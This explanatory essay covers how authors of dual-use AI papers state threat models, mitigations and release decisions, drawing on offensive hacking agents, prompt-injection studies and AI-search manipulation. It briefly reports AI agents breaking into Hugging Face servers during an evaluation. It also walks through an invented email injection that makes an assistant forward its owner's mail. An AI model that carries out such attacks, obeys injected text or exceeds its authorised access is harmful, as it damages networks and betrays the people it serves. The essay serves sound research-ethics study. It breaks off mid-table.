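# Threat models, mitigations and release decisions in dual-use AI research papers

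## What authors of dual-use AI papers are expected to explain

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers programs that break into computers, models that can design toxic molecules as well as medicines, and methods for getting past the safety training of AI models. Since about 2018, researchers, conferences and policy groups have increasingly asked people who publish such work to explain who could misuse it, what they did to prevent misuse, and why they released or withheld their code, models and data.

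### An agent that breaks into test networks

Companies hire red teams, specialists who attack a client's network to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The work is slow and expensive. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that does much of this work without a human operator. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans the attack in high-level steps, such as scanning a network, infecting a machine or copying out data, and separate programs carry out each step. The researchers tested the system on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. It captured at least one critical machine or data store in 37 of them, while the best alternative they tried did so in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The networks had no defenders and only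 publicly known weaknesses, so a well-guarded company would probably be harder to attack.

Singer and colleagues accept that real attackers could use their system, Incalmo, against companies, and that such tools make attacks easier to carry out. To help prevent misuse, they told leading model vendors about their results so that the vendors could watch for this kind of use and build safeguards if they chose to. They released everything: the system, the test networks and the tools for reproducing earlier work. Under the heading "Decision", they say they went ahead because they believe the benefits outweigh the harms, and they point to a history of security tools that helped defenders more than attackers.

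Some of these answers are stronger than others. The warning to vendors had some substance, because a safeguard in OpenAI's interface blocked the attacks and kept Singer and colleagues from testing several of the company's models. But a vendor's safeguard does not stop someone who runs a freely downloadable model, and they expect such models to become good enough to drive Incalmo. They also describe Incalmo's risks as similar to those of earlier attack tools, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 37 networks against 3.

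Other researchers doing similar work have answered differently. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, presented Cochise, an agent that takes over user accounts in a simulated company network. Their four-sentence ethics statement acknowledges that security tools are dual-use, appeals to a consensus in favour of openness and announces the release of code and logs, but does not discuss who might misuse them. *PentestEval* (2025), a set of tests for the same kind of attack, more cautiously promises a review of its materials before release to remove credentials, exploit outputs and details of particular deployments.

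### The terms

Offensive AI research builds or improves AI methods for attacking systems, people or other AI models. Incalmo and Cochise are autonomous offensive agents, a narrower class. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; extended in 2026), an audit of 54 papers, defines such an agent as software in which one or more language models repeatedly observe a target, then choose and execute hostile actions against it. The paper argues that an agent places a heavier burden on its authors than a measurement study would, because anyone who obtains the agent can point it at a target that never consented, and because its potential harm grows as the underlying models improve. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that a newer generation of models raised Cochise's success rate by a factor of 16 to 25. Cochise's authors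 could not have measured this increase when they released the code in February 2025.

"Threat model" has two meanings in this field. An attack threat model describes the goals, knowledge, access and resources of the attacker a paper assumes. The attacker in the Incalmo paper wants a critical asset, knows only published weaknesses and meets no resistance. A misuse threat model describes who could misuse the published work, how, and with what effect. A paper can include a precise attack threat model but only a vague account of misuse. Singer and colleagues describe their test attacks in detail, but they refer to the people who might misuse Incalmo only as "bad actors" and don't estimate which of them would gain most from it.

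The term "mitigation" also covers two different things. An experiment safeguard keeps the study itself from doing harm, for instance by confining the agent to an isolated network. A misuse mitigation protects the public from misuse of the published work. A warning to model vendors may do this, but an isolated network does not protect the public once the code is released. Residual harm is harm that remains possible after mitigation and that the authors accept.

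An artifact is anything that authors might release with a paper, such as code, prompts, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The release decision is whether, when and to whom to release each artifact. Authors usually explain this decision in an ethics statement, the part of the paper that discusses harms, benefits and safeguards.

### How a paper reaches the public

Computer science papers usually first appear as preprints, which the authors post on an open server such as arXiv before peer review. They often put the code in a public repository at the same time. They also submit the paper to a conference or journal, where other researchers judge it and, at some venues, refer ethical concerns to a separate committee. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings or an issue of the journal. Some venues also check the artifacts. Cochise went through most of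 these stages. Its preprint and code came out in February 2025 and the journal version in 2026. A replication report with the same main title, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), appeared in March of that year, over a year after the code became public.

A norm can be applied at several points along this route. The funder and the university's ethics board come first, and either can stop a study before it starts. But Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, explain that US boards often have the capacity to examine only how a study treats its direct subjects, and that many European institutions have no formal ethics review of research ideas. They describe researchers who submitted deliberately flawed code to open-source projects to see whether the maintainers would notice. Neither the researchers nor their board had recognised the maintainers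 as human subjects, and the researchers withdrew the paper after an outcry. A study of an agent that attacks only virtual machines has no human subjects, so such a board may never see it.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, addresses its advice on publication to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Each of these groups can undo the work of another. In one of the Partnership's hypothetical cases, a team withholds its training data out of caution, and a conference that requires all data to be public then rejects the paper.

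Only the third group can impose an outside ethics review on a finished paper, and that review usually comes after the preprint, when a rejection can't take back the copies people have already downloaded. Many papers never reach that stage. Happe and Cito found 19 of their 54 papers only by following citations, because these were preprints that the main index of published work did not list. Of those 19, 68% released code or prompts, compared with 40% of the indexed papers. The preprints also discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, although no difference between the two sets of papers was statistically significant.

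Authors can address ethics even when no reviewer requires it. Incalmo, which the audit still listed as a preprint in 2026, has an ethics section that analyzes each affected group and states an explicit decision to proceed. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, expects both. The authors may well have written the section with such a conference in mind, in which case a venue's rules can influence a preprint before it is submitted there.

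### Where the expectations came from

Since the 1990s, security researchers have argued over how to disclose software flaws. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw openly so that defenders know about it and the vendor has to act. Vendors and emergency response teams have preferred that researchers privately warn whoever can fix the flaw, and publish only after allowing time for a fix. People used to call this "responsible disclosure", but Kohno and colleagues note that the name reflects one side's view of what is responsible. It is now usually called coordinated disclosure.

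Coordinated disclosure requires someone who can fix the problem. The Partnership on AI points out that realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human vision, so it is unclear whom to notify. General-purpose attack agents raise a similar difficulty because they do not target a flaw in one vendor's product. Singer and colleagues adapted the practice by warning the companies whose models plan the attacks, since those companies can refuse to assist even though they cannot repair the networks under attack.

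*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) is the fullest early statement of what security researchers owe the public. The working group they led, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, issued a draft in December 2011 and amended it in August 2012 after public comment. The report takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guide to research on human subjects, and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Happe and Cito later used all four principles to build their audit.

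| Principle | What it asks of researchers | What Happe and Cito look for under it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Obtain informed consent; respect people whom the research affects without their taking part | Ethics review where a study involves people or outside systems |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm; maximise probable benefits; assess both systematically | Who benefits, how authors release artifacts, advice for defenders |
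| Justice | Select subjects fairly; share burdens and benefits fairly | Harms weighed against benefits |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law; be transparent about methods and results; be accountable | Recognition of dual use, disclosure of vulnerabilities |

The working group also widened the scope of research ethics from studies with human subjects to any study that could harm people, including people who never took part. *The Menlo Report* counts malicious actors among the stakeholders and tells researchers to consider how such actors might use published results, and whether that harm might outweigh the benefits. This analysis is the core of a misuse threat model, and requiring it makes authors, rather than reviewers, responsible for raising plausible risks. The principles do not settle whether to release a given tool, because beneficence may count against publishing an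 attack agent while transparency about methods and results counts in favour.

Biologists have already faced the question of whether some results are too dangerous to publish in full. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on avian flu that could spread between mammals. In 2018 another journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists feared that it could help someone bring back smallpox. Happe and colleagues propose similar oversight for offensive AI. Review boards would judge the risk of proliferation before publication, and nobody would openly publish a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. They also note that the comparison fails on cost, because a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas copying and running an AI agent costs very little.

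Machine-learning researchers had made openness their default. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, was among the first documents to acknowledge that limited release is sometimes better. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) could name only two others: OpenAI's charter and a checklist from a European Union expert group. The essay, written while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2, concluded that the field had no agreement on what researchers owe the public when they publish. It listed what authors should weigh, including how likely and how reversible a harm would be, and what society would lose if the work stayed unpublished. Crootof also conceded that a company can cite danger as a pretext for keeping commercial secrets, and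 that a strict rule of precaution would hold back a good deal of useful work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their research.

### Custom, venue rule and law

Most of these expectations are customs, though venues have turned a growing share of them into rules. An author who ignores a custom may face criticism from colleagues but no formal penalty. The Menlo principles began as customs because the working group declined to recommend any means of enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected and urged the department to follow federal privacy laws instead of adopting unenforceable principles (EPIC, 2012).

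Conferences have since added some enforcement. In 2026, six security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that handle ethics inadequately. Four of them refer authors to the Menlo Report. A conference's rules apply only to people who want to publish there, and the heaviest penalty is usually rejection.

Wherever an author publishes, the law affects AI papers mainly through funding conditions, export controls and product regulation. These generally don't require the author to describe misuse in the paper. The US rules on dangerous biology are a condition of federal funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, explains that the policy of 20 July 2026 replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research and is not meant to impede publication. The policy places few restrictions on AI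 work. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), purely computational research is not prohibited unless it involves an "entity of concern", even if it designs new biological agents. A proposal to make such an agent in the laboratory can be prohibited.

Export controls come closer to covering offensive AI. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on trade in arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list. Security researchers protested that the controls would hinder routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the 2013 text as written, and the member states later narrowed it. A 2021 European Union regulation also covers intrusion software.

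The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. Happe and colleagues doubt that the exemption always still applies after publication, because releasing an agent under an open-source licence might itself count as putting it into service. The agent would then fall under the Act if it also qualified as "high-risk".

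## Weighing whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Custom and law leave much of the decision to authors, who must judge whether publishing a dual-use result would help attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed assessing this factor by factor. They borrowed the offense-defense balance from international relations, where it describes how easy attacking is compared with defending, and applied it to a single piece of knowledge.

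Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out accidents, unemployment, military instability and the general benefits of science. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders might therefore still be worth publishing for what it adds to science or the economy.

### The framework

The first factor for attackers is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would get the knowledge without the paper, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. If they probably would, publication helps them little.

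A paper helps attackers only if they notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. A paper that contains everything needed for an attack is more dangerous than one that takes a large investment to apply. Defensive work can also help attackers, because the design of a detector shows them what to evade.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what researchers release. An original insight is most useful to capable attackers who had almost reached it. Code is most useful to people who could not rebuild the system from its description, and model weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

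Defenders, like attackers, may already know what a paper discloses or be unable to use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, while a new kind of lock has to be installed on every door.

The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so two people could agree on each one and still disagree about the overall balance. It is more useful for finding the factual claim that an argument for publication depends on. Authors can also use it to compare forms of release, such as a paper without code, instead of choosing only between publishing and not publishing.

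### A software flaw and a faked voice

In 2019, criminals used AI-generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. The table uses Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning to compare this kind of deception with an ordinary software flaw.

| Question | Software flaw | Faked voice or text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Some states might, but many others lack the expertise and computing power |
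| Can they apply it? | Easily, if someone supplies working attack code | Easily, if someone supplies code and model weights |
| Can defenders find a fix? | Usually, and often within weeks | Only in part, because detectors can be evaded and raise false alarms |
| Does the fix spread? | Automatic updates deliver it to many users | Large numbers of people would have to change their habits |

The last two rows account for most of the difference. People recognise one another by voice, and this habit is too useful to give up. Telling the public to be more suspicious may also make people stop believing true information. Software that detects fake voices would have to monitor phone calls, and would sometimes flag real voices.

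Detecting fake text has a similar weakness. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect it. When they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of those remaining articles.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They reasoned from the features of each field and did not measure what happened after past publications.

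A company can in principle fix the weaknesses that Incalmo exploits, but no patch stops the system from making skilled attacks easier to carry out.

Even software flaws can be harder to fix than the table suggests. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on both exploiting and repairing the same flaws. In five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions, agents scored higher on repair in two and on attack in three. Of 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws, an agent running GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while one running the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175.

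Some of the defences also failed quickly. After an agent stopped the original attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, although some of those tests may have run before the agent had finished its fix. A vendor's engineers might do better than an unaided agent. Still, authors who justify publication by saying that a fix exists should test it against other attacks besides the one in their paper.

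### How AI researchers borrowed the security custom

Much of the language of this debate came from computer security. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also used security arguments. The Grover team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous, but when his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

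A week after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Elastic's *Why we release our security research* defended the release of a tool that learns to alter malicious files until an AI-based virus scanner misses them. The researchers, from Endgame, a security company that later joined Elastic, argued that attackers had easier and cheaper methods, and that the tool had been published with the best known defence. But they accepted that fake text and images exploit human perception, which nobody can patch. In an argument close to the idea of a Goldilocks zone, they also thought that states could rebuild GPT-2, but that this was no reason to give it to "every script kiddie on the internet", meaning people who run attack tools they could not write.

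### What people disagree about

AI researchers have good reasons to value openness, which spreads the benefits of research and lets others check and extend it. The Endgame researchers added that open release exposes models whose published results were cherry-picked. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) and *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) examined why people who share these values still disagree about release. Some people treat openness as a principle that no risk can override. Most of the other disagreements concern the size of the harms, whether withholding research is effective, and how dangerous later systems will be.

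The best argument for caution is that a harmful technique becomes much harder to stop once it is easy to use and profitable, an effect that Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "access ratchet". Supporters of openness reply that withholding does harm too, because it can give a few rich laboratories and countries control over AI and can frighten the public by making ordinary advances look like weapons. The concern about power applies far more to a leading company that keeps its best model secret than to a university group that leaves attack code out of a paper.

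Sceptics of withholding research argue that if enough people want a technology, somebody will build it, and that open research makes defences easier to build. Supporters argue that delay gives defenders time and that small obstacles stop many people. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in live video. Its creators did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Once websites offered realistic fake faces to anyone, however, people with no technical skill could use them for fake accounts. These are only two examples, and demand for the two techniques may have differed.

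**How dangerous later systems will be.** Those who expected rapid progress wanted to develop publication norms before anyone urgently needed them. Others saw little reason to restrict fairly harmless research because of a danger that might never arrive. Progress since 2019 supports the first view. Newer models have greatly strengthened Cochise, for example. Heldt and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation, broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This doesn't prove that withholding papers would have helped, but it supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a paper by the methods likely to grow out of it. For example, one objection to OpenAI's caution was that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer for propaganda, but before the end of 2019 both Grover and Salesforce's model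 could write text to fit details such as a headline.

### Whether attackers use published research

Many of these arguments depend on whether attackers use published research, which is difficult to observe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence that attackers have adopted AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence. These sources rarely show whether AI caused a trend. Tracing an attack to a particular paper would be even harder.

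*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compared research demonstrations with real attacks, stage by stage. Researchers had shown that AI could help with most stages, but as of early 2025 there were few public reports of criminals using it to exploit software flaws or steal credentials. AI developers have since reported more misuse of their models. The gap between demonstrations and reported attacks is also hard to interpret, because attackers may have ignored the research or their victims may not have recognised its use.

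In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed individual attacks in Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to persuade the models guarding other accounts to grant access. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account. The researchers analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, comparing the attacks each player received with similar ones circulating at the time that never reached that player.

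Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. Owners of breached accounts who returned within a week also changed their defences in 78% of cases. The success rate of attacks from the same family then fell by 24.5 percentage points against those players, relative to other defenders.

Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, so the visible attacks helped existing attackers more than they drew in new ones. But the game is a poor guide to how often criminals would copy an attack from a paper, because it rewarded attacks, and copying took seconds and carried no legal risk. The study is better evidence that one disclosure can help both sides, and that people prefer to copy an attack they know has worked.

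### "Attackers already have this"

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) rely partly on this justification in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They studied ten AI search services, which answer questions by summarising web pages and citing them. Almost anyone can post on many of the sites these services often cite. The researchers invented a concept, published articles about it on such sites, and found that eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days.

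The researchers acknowledge that manipulators could use their methods, but give three reasons for publishing: companies already sell this kind of manipulation, the measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, and without the measurements nobody could assess how serious the problem is. They also promise not to release their templates for generating posts or other tools that would make misuse easier.

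As evidence of a commercial market, the researchers surveyed sellers and found 13 companies that advertised help with becoming visible in AI answers. Much of this work is monitoring answers and writing content, which need not be deceptive. Three companies according to the paper's text, or six according to its table, advertised posting material across several outside sites. The researchers then paid one seller $14 to promote another invented topic. Within 28 minutes the seller had placed 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour the AI assistant Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its made-up details.

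This shows that at least one seller could already do it for very little money. Four of the five sites were among those the researchers had found AI services preferred, so the seller seems to have known where to post. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single purchase on a subject with no competing information. It does not show that other manipulators know what the paper measured, such as how many posts on a rarely cited site it takes to match one on a popular site. The case for publishing the general finding is therefore stronger than the case for publishing every detail, and withholding the templates is consistent with that.

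To use this justification well, authors need to show which attackers already have the capability and whether their existing tools are as cheap and effective as the new one. Showing that the most capable governments have it is not enough, since publication may matter most to less capable attackers. Authors also need to distinguish between knowing that an attack is possible and having a working version, because the added danger, or marginal risk, depends on the gap between the two.

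### "Defenders need to know"

The claim that publication helps defenders is strongest when a particular defender does not know about a problem and could act on it. If a technology has one obvious misuse, warning people about it adds little. Large technology companies may also have discovered the problem already, because they employ many AI researchers. Some knowledge is also of little use for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

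The AI search study partly meets this test. The companies that run the services can change how they choose sources for all their users at once, which is much easier than changing how the public responds to voices on the telephone. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services, and six acknowledged the reports. But the researchers have not tested the defences they propose, such as limiting how much an answer relies on one site. The private reports also weaken the claim that these companies needed a public paper. The case is stronger for other researchers and policymakers, because nobody had warned them privately.

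Authors who claim that publication helps defenders should name those defenders, say what they could do with the information, and explain why a private warning would not be enough. They should also consider how much detail defenders need. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether describing the technique, without the full text of the attack, would preserve the defensive benefit while reducing reuse. This cannot be determined from their data because the game always showed players the complete text.

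### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude altogether the argument that another group will publish anyway. If every group publishes because it expects another to, their shared expectation causes the outcome each treats as inevitable. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

One objection to withholding a paper is that a single group cannot decide for the whole field. Some researchers may hold back while others publish and gain an advantage, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem." If a rival paper is due next month, withholding may achieve only a month's delay. The value of that delay depends on what defenders could do with it, and a month may be long enough to write a patch for a software flaw.

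Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could do the same, and that partial publication was therefore futile. They showed that people outside a major laboratory could rebuild the model. But OpenAI had already published a description of it, so we can infer little from their success about whether outsiders would have had the original idea. It is better evidence against withholding weights after publishing a method than against withholding the method itself.

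An author who relies on this justification should be able to point to comparable work in progress, say roughly when it will appear, and show that it will include the same dangerous details. A general belief that the field moves quickly is not enough, particularly if the other group plans to publish without code.

### When weighing harms does not settle the matter

These tests all compare consequences, but researchers may also owe people something that does not depend on the balance of benefits and harms. Kohno and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which researchers find a security flaw in a wireless medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can repair the device. In this scenario, no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach the field nothing new.

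Someone who weighs harms would keep the flaw secret, because disclosure would frighten patients, and some might have the implant removed or refuse one, losing years of life to avoid an attack that will never happen. But someone who reasons from rights would disclose it, because patients are entitled to make an informed choice about what is in their bodies, even if most of them would rather not know.

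Shevlane and Dafoe's framework cannot decide this case because no attacker will use the information and no defender can act on it. The scenario is deliberately artificial, and real cases are less clear-cut. If disclosure led to attacks on more implants, a rights-based analysis would also have to include the rights of those patients. Real researchers could also involve a regulator instead of deciding alone.

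Kohno and colleagues do not say which approach is correct, and they warn researchers against choosing whichever one supports a decision they have already made. They developed the scenarios partly because conference committee members sometimes disagree about a paper without noticing that some are weighing outcomes while others are defending rights. An ethics statement that only lists benefits and harms may satisfy the first group without answering the second group's objections.

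## Writing the threat model

In a threat model, authors set out their reasoning about attackers so that others can check it. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) released a new version of their network attack agent as a simple standard for comparing other agents. They clearly define their attack threat model, in which the attacker has already broken in and controls a Linux machine that can reach the target network. The paper excludes how the attacker got in, for example by phishing, and attackers who steer the agent by hand. The agent attacks only the test network. Readers can tell from this which real attacks the results might apply to.

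Their account of misuse is much less detailed. They concede that readable code also helps attackers, but they expect the work to benefit mainly researchers and defenders, because attackers will use ready-made tools instead of building their own. But Cochise is itself a ready-made tool, since anyone can download it under a permissive licence. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone used an open-source harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) to hack Thailand's finance ministry. This shows that attackers use open-source agent software, though not that they use academic prototypes.

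### What USENIX Security asks for

In the call for papers for its 2026 security conference, USENIX tells researchers submitting machine learning papers to provide a threat model covering the attackers they envision, the threat surfaces (the parts of the system open to attack), and the attack's generality and practicality. The instruction appears in a section for papers on the security or privacy of machine learning itself, but USENIX files PentestGPT, an earlier AI tool for breaking into test systems, under systems security. Researchers who build similar agents might therefore conclude that the rule does not apply to them, although its wording covers "all papers submitted".

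The table gives weak and sufficient answers for an invented paper. The paper describes an attack in which an email containing hidden instructions makes an AI assistant forward its owner's messages to a stranger. The figures are also invented.

| Item | Empty answer | Sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "A malicious actor" | Anyone who can email the victim and pay for 200 test queries, without seeing the assistant's instructions or weights |
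| Threat surfaces | "The language model" | The email text, which the assistant reads alongside its owner's requests, and its ability to forward mail without asking |
| Generality | "The attack should transfer to other assistants" | It worked on four of five assistants from three companies, and failed on the one that asks before forwarding |
| Practicality | "The attack is cheap and realistic" | It worked in 30 of 100 tries with the spam filter on, cost $2 a try, and requires the owner to request a summary of the inbox |

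An attacker's access and budget matter more in a threat model than their motive. Most people cannot carry out an attack that requires a model's weights unless the developer publishes them, which opens the attack to anyone.

When a paper names the threat surfaces, defenders can see what they can change. USENIX notes that these surfaces can include parts of the system other than the learning algorithm. In the invented case, the company could leave the model unchanged and make the assistant ask for confirmation before it forwards anything.

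Claims of generality need tests on more than one target. A user can adapt Cochise to another environment by rewriting its scenario prompt, but Happe and Cito tested the new version on only one network, with two models, so its success rate elsewhere is unknown. Their evidence for practicality is stronger, because they report accounts captured per hour and the cost per account, with the spread across five runs.

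### Are the attackers realistic?

Practitioners sometimes complain that academic papers study unrealistic attackers, such as those who know everything about their target, can query it without limit or never face a defender. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, supports the complaint about missing defenders. It concludes that tests of AI attackers should now include people who can detect and counter an attack, but adds that such tests are much harder and more expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

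Researchers can reply that some questions require an unusually strong attacker. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows exactly how it works should also withstand one who knows less, and a defence that stops only weak attackers may be of little use. Starting inside the network is also more realistic than it looks. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, the first Cochise paper, starts there because ransomware attacks often involve an intruder who is already inside.

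This reply works for the attack threat model but not for the misuse threat model, where authors have to estimate what real people would do. Assuming an attacker with unlimited skill and money would make every paper look harmless, because such an attacker would not need the paper.

### Building the misuse threat model

The closest thing to a template comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote about AI models whose weights anyone can download, and asked how much these add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

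1. Identify the threat, including the attackers, their resources and their method.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Authors can apply the same steps to a publication by asking what the risk would be without their paper.

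**The misuser.** The Incalmo paper's term, "bad actors", is too vague because a lone hacker and a state-backed group have different resources and methods. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists adversaries among the people a security paper may affect. In one of its examples, adversaries could misuse a tool that tests the network software in embedded devices, either by exploiting the disclosed flaws before vendors fix them or by running the tool on other products to find new flaws. An author would still need to say who is likely to do either.

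Estimates of the skill and money an attack requires should include failed attempts. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had two AI agents write attacks on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The agents solved most of the tasks in under an hour, and a run that used its full allowance cost about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5. But Heelan ran each agent ten times, so an attacker who needed all ten runs could pay up to about $300.

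The skill required is harder to judge. In an earlier RAND study, people given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking exercises, even when they had technical training. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a coding agent, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

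However, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies got the best results from the newest models when experienced researchers checked which findings were real weaknesses. The difference may be that an agent in a hacking exercise learns when it has succeeded, while an audit of real software can produce many plausible but false findings.

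Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people may soon be able to break into many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. The likely victims of an agent that relies on published weaknesses are therefore organisations that are slow to install updates. A bank with a full-time security team would be a more alarming example of a target, but a poor one.

In its ethics statement, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) defends releasing an attack agent partly by arguing that the release adds minimal risk, given other published work and how easily people can build such tools. But the statement also presents the agent as an alternative to closed commercial products that many people cannot get. If the release gives defenders something new, it probably also gives attackers something new. Testing the best open alternative on the same targets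 would show how much the release adds.

Some existing defences work regardless of how an attacker prepared the attack. Email filters, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Authors should also consider new defences that people could realistically build, including ones that use the same AI models.

**What the paper adds.** An agent's performance comes partly from its language model, which attackers can get without the paper, and partly from its harness, the code that runs the model as an agent. Happe and Cito argue that their results show the danger of the models more than that of their harness, Cochise, whose core is only 597 lines of code. But in their pilot runs, a minimal general-purpose agent made the first break-in and did not go on to a multi-stage takeover, which Cochise can achieve. The harness therefore seems to add something an attacker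 would want. It is easier to argue that *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) adds little for attackers, because it tests existing coding agents on deliberately vulnerable software and introduces no new attack tool.

**The uncertainty.** Authors should say which assumptions their conclusion depends on, so that readers can tell when it no longer holds.

### How well the framework has worked

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this did not mean they were wrong.

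They also worked through two cases. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, get around its safeguards and run it on an ordinary laptop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too.

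The low estimate by Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The last assumption now looks weaker because, in tests by Heldt and colleagues, the newer agent exploited more flaws than it repaired, unlike the older one. Those tests measured a task related to searching for flaws, not the search itself. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, readers can see which part of the analysis needs revising.

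Later policy work took up the framework. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarised its six steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, and applies the most to open models that surpass the best closed ones. It notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives, and that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can weaken a model's safeguards through further training. It recommends setting explicit triggers for new evaluations.

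Comparing each new tool only with its immediate predecessors can also hide a gradual change. If five papers in a row each reduce the cost of an attack by 20%, every author can truthfully report a modest effect, but the papers together reduce the cost by about two thirds. Also comparing each tool with those available at a fixed earlier date would reveal the cumulative reduction.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of risk and does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits, or account for what society loses when developers withhold a model. Researchers can therefore use it to write most of a misuse threat model, but they need more than the framework to decide whether to release.

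### A worked example

Suppose a paper presents a new agent for breaking into machines. Existing tools succeed on 30% of machines at $20 a try, and the new agent succeeds on 45% at $4 a try. All numbers in this example are invented.

The average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by the success rate. For existing tools this is $20 ÷ 0.30, or about $67. For the new agent it is $4 ÷ 0.45, or about $9.

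| Tool | Success rate | Cost per try | Cost per success | Machines captured for $2,000 |
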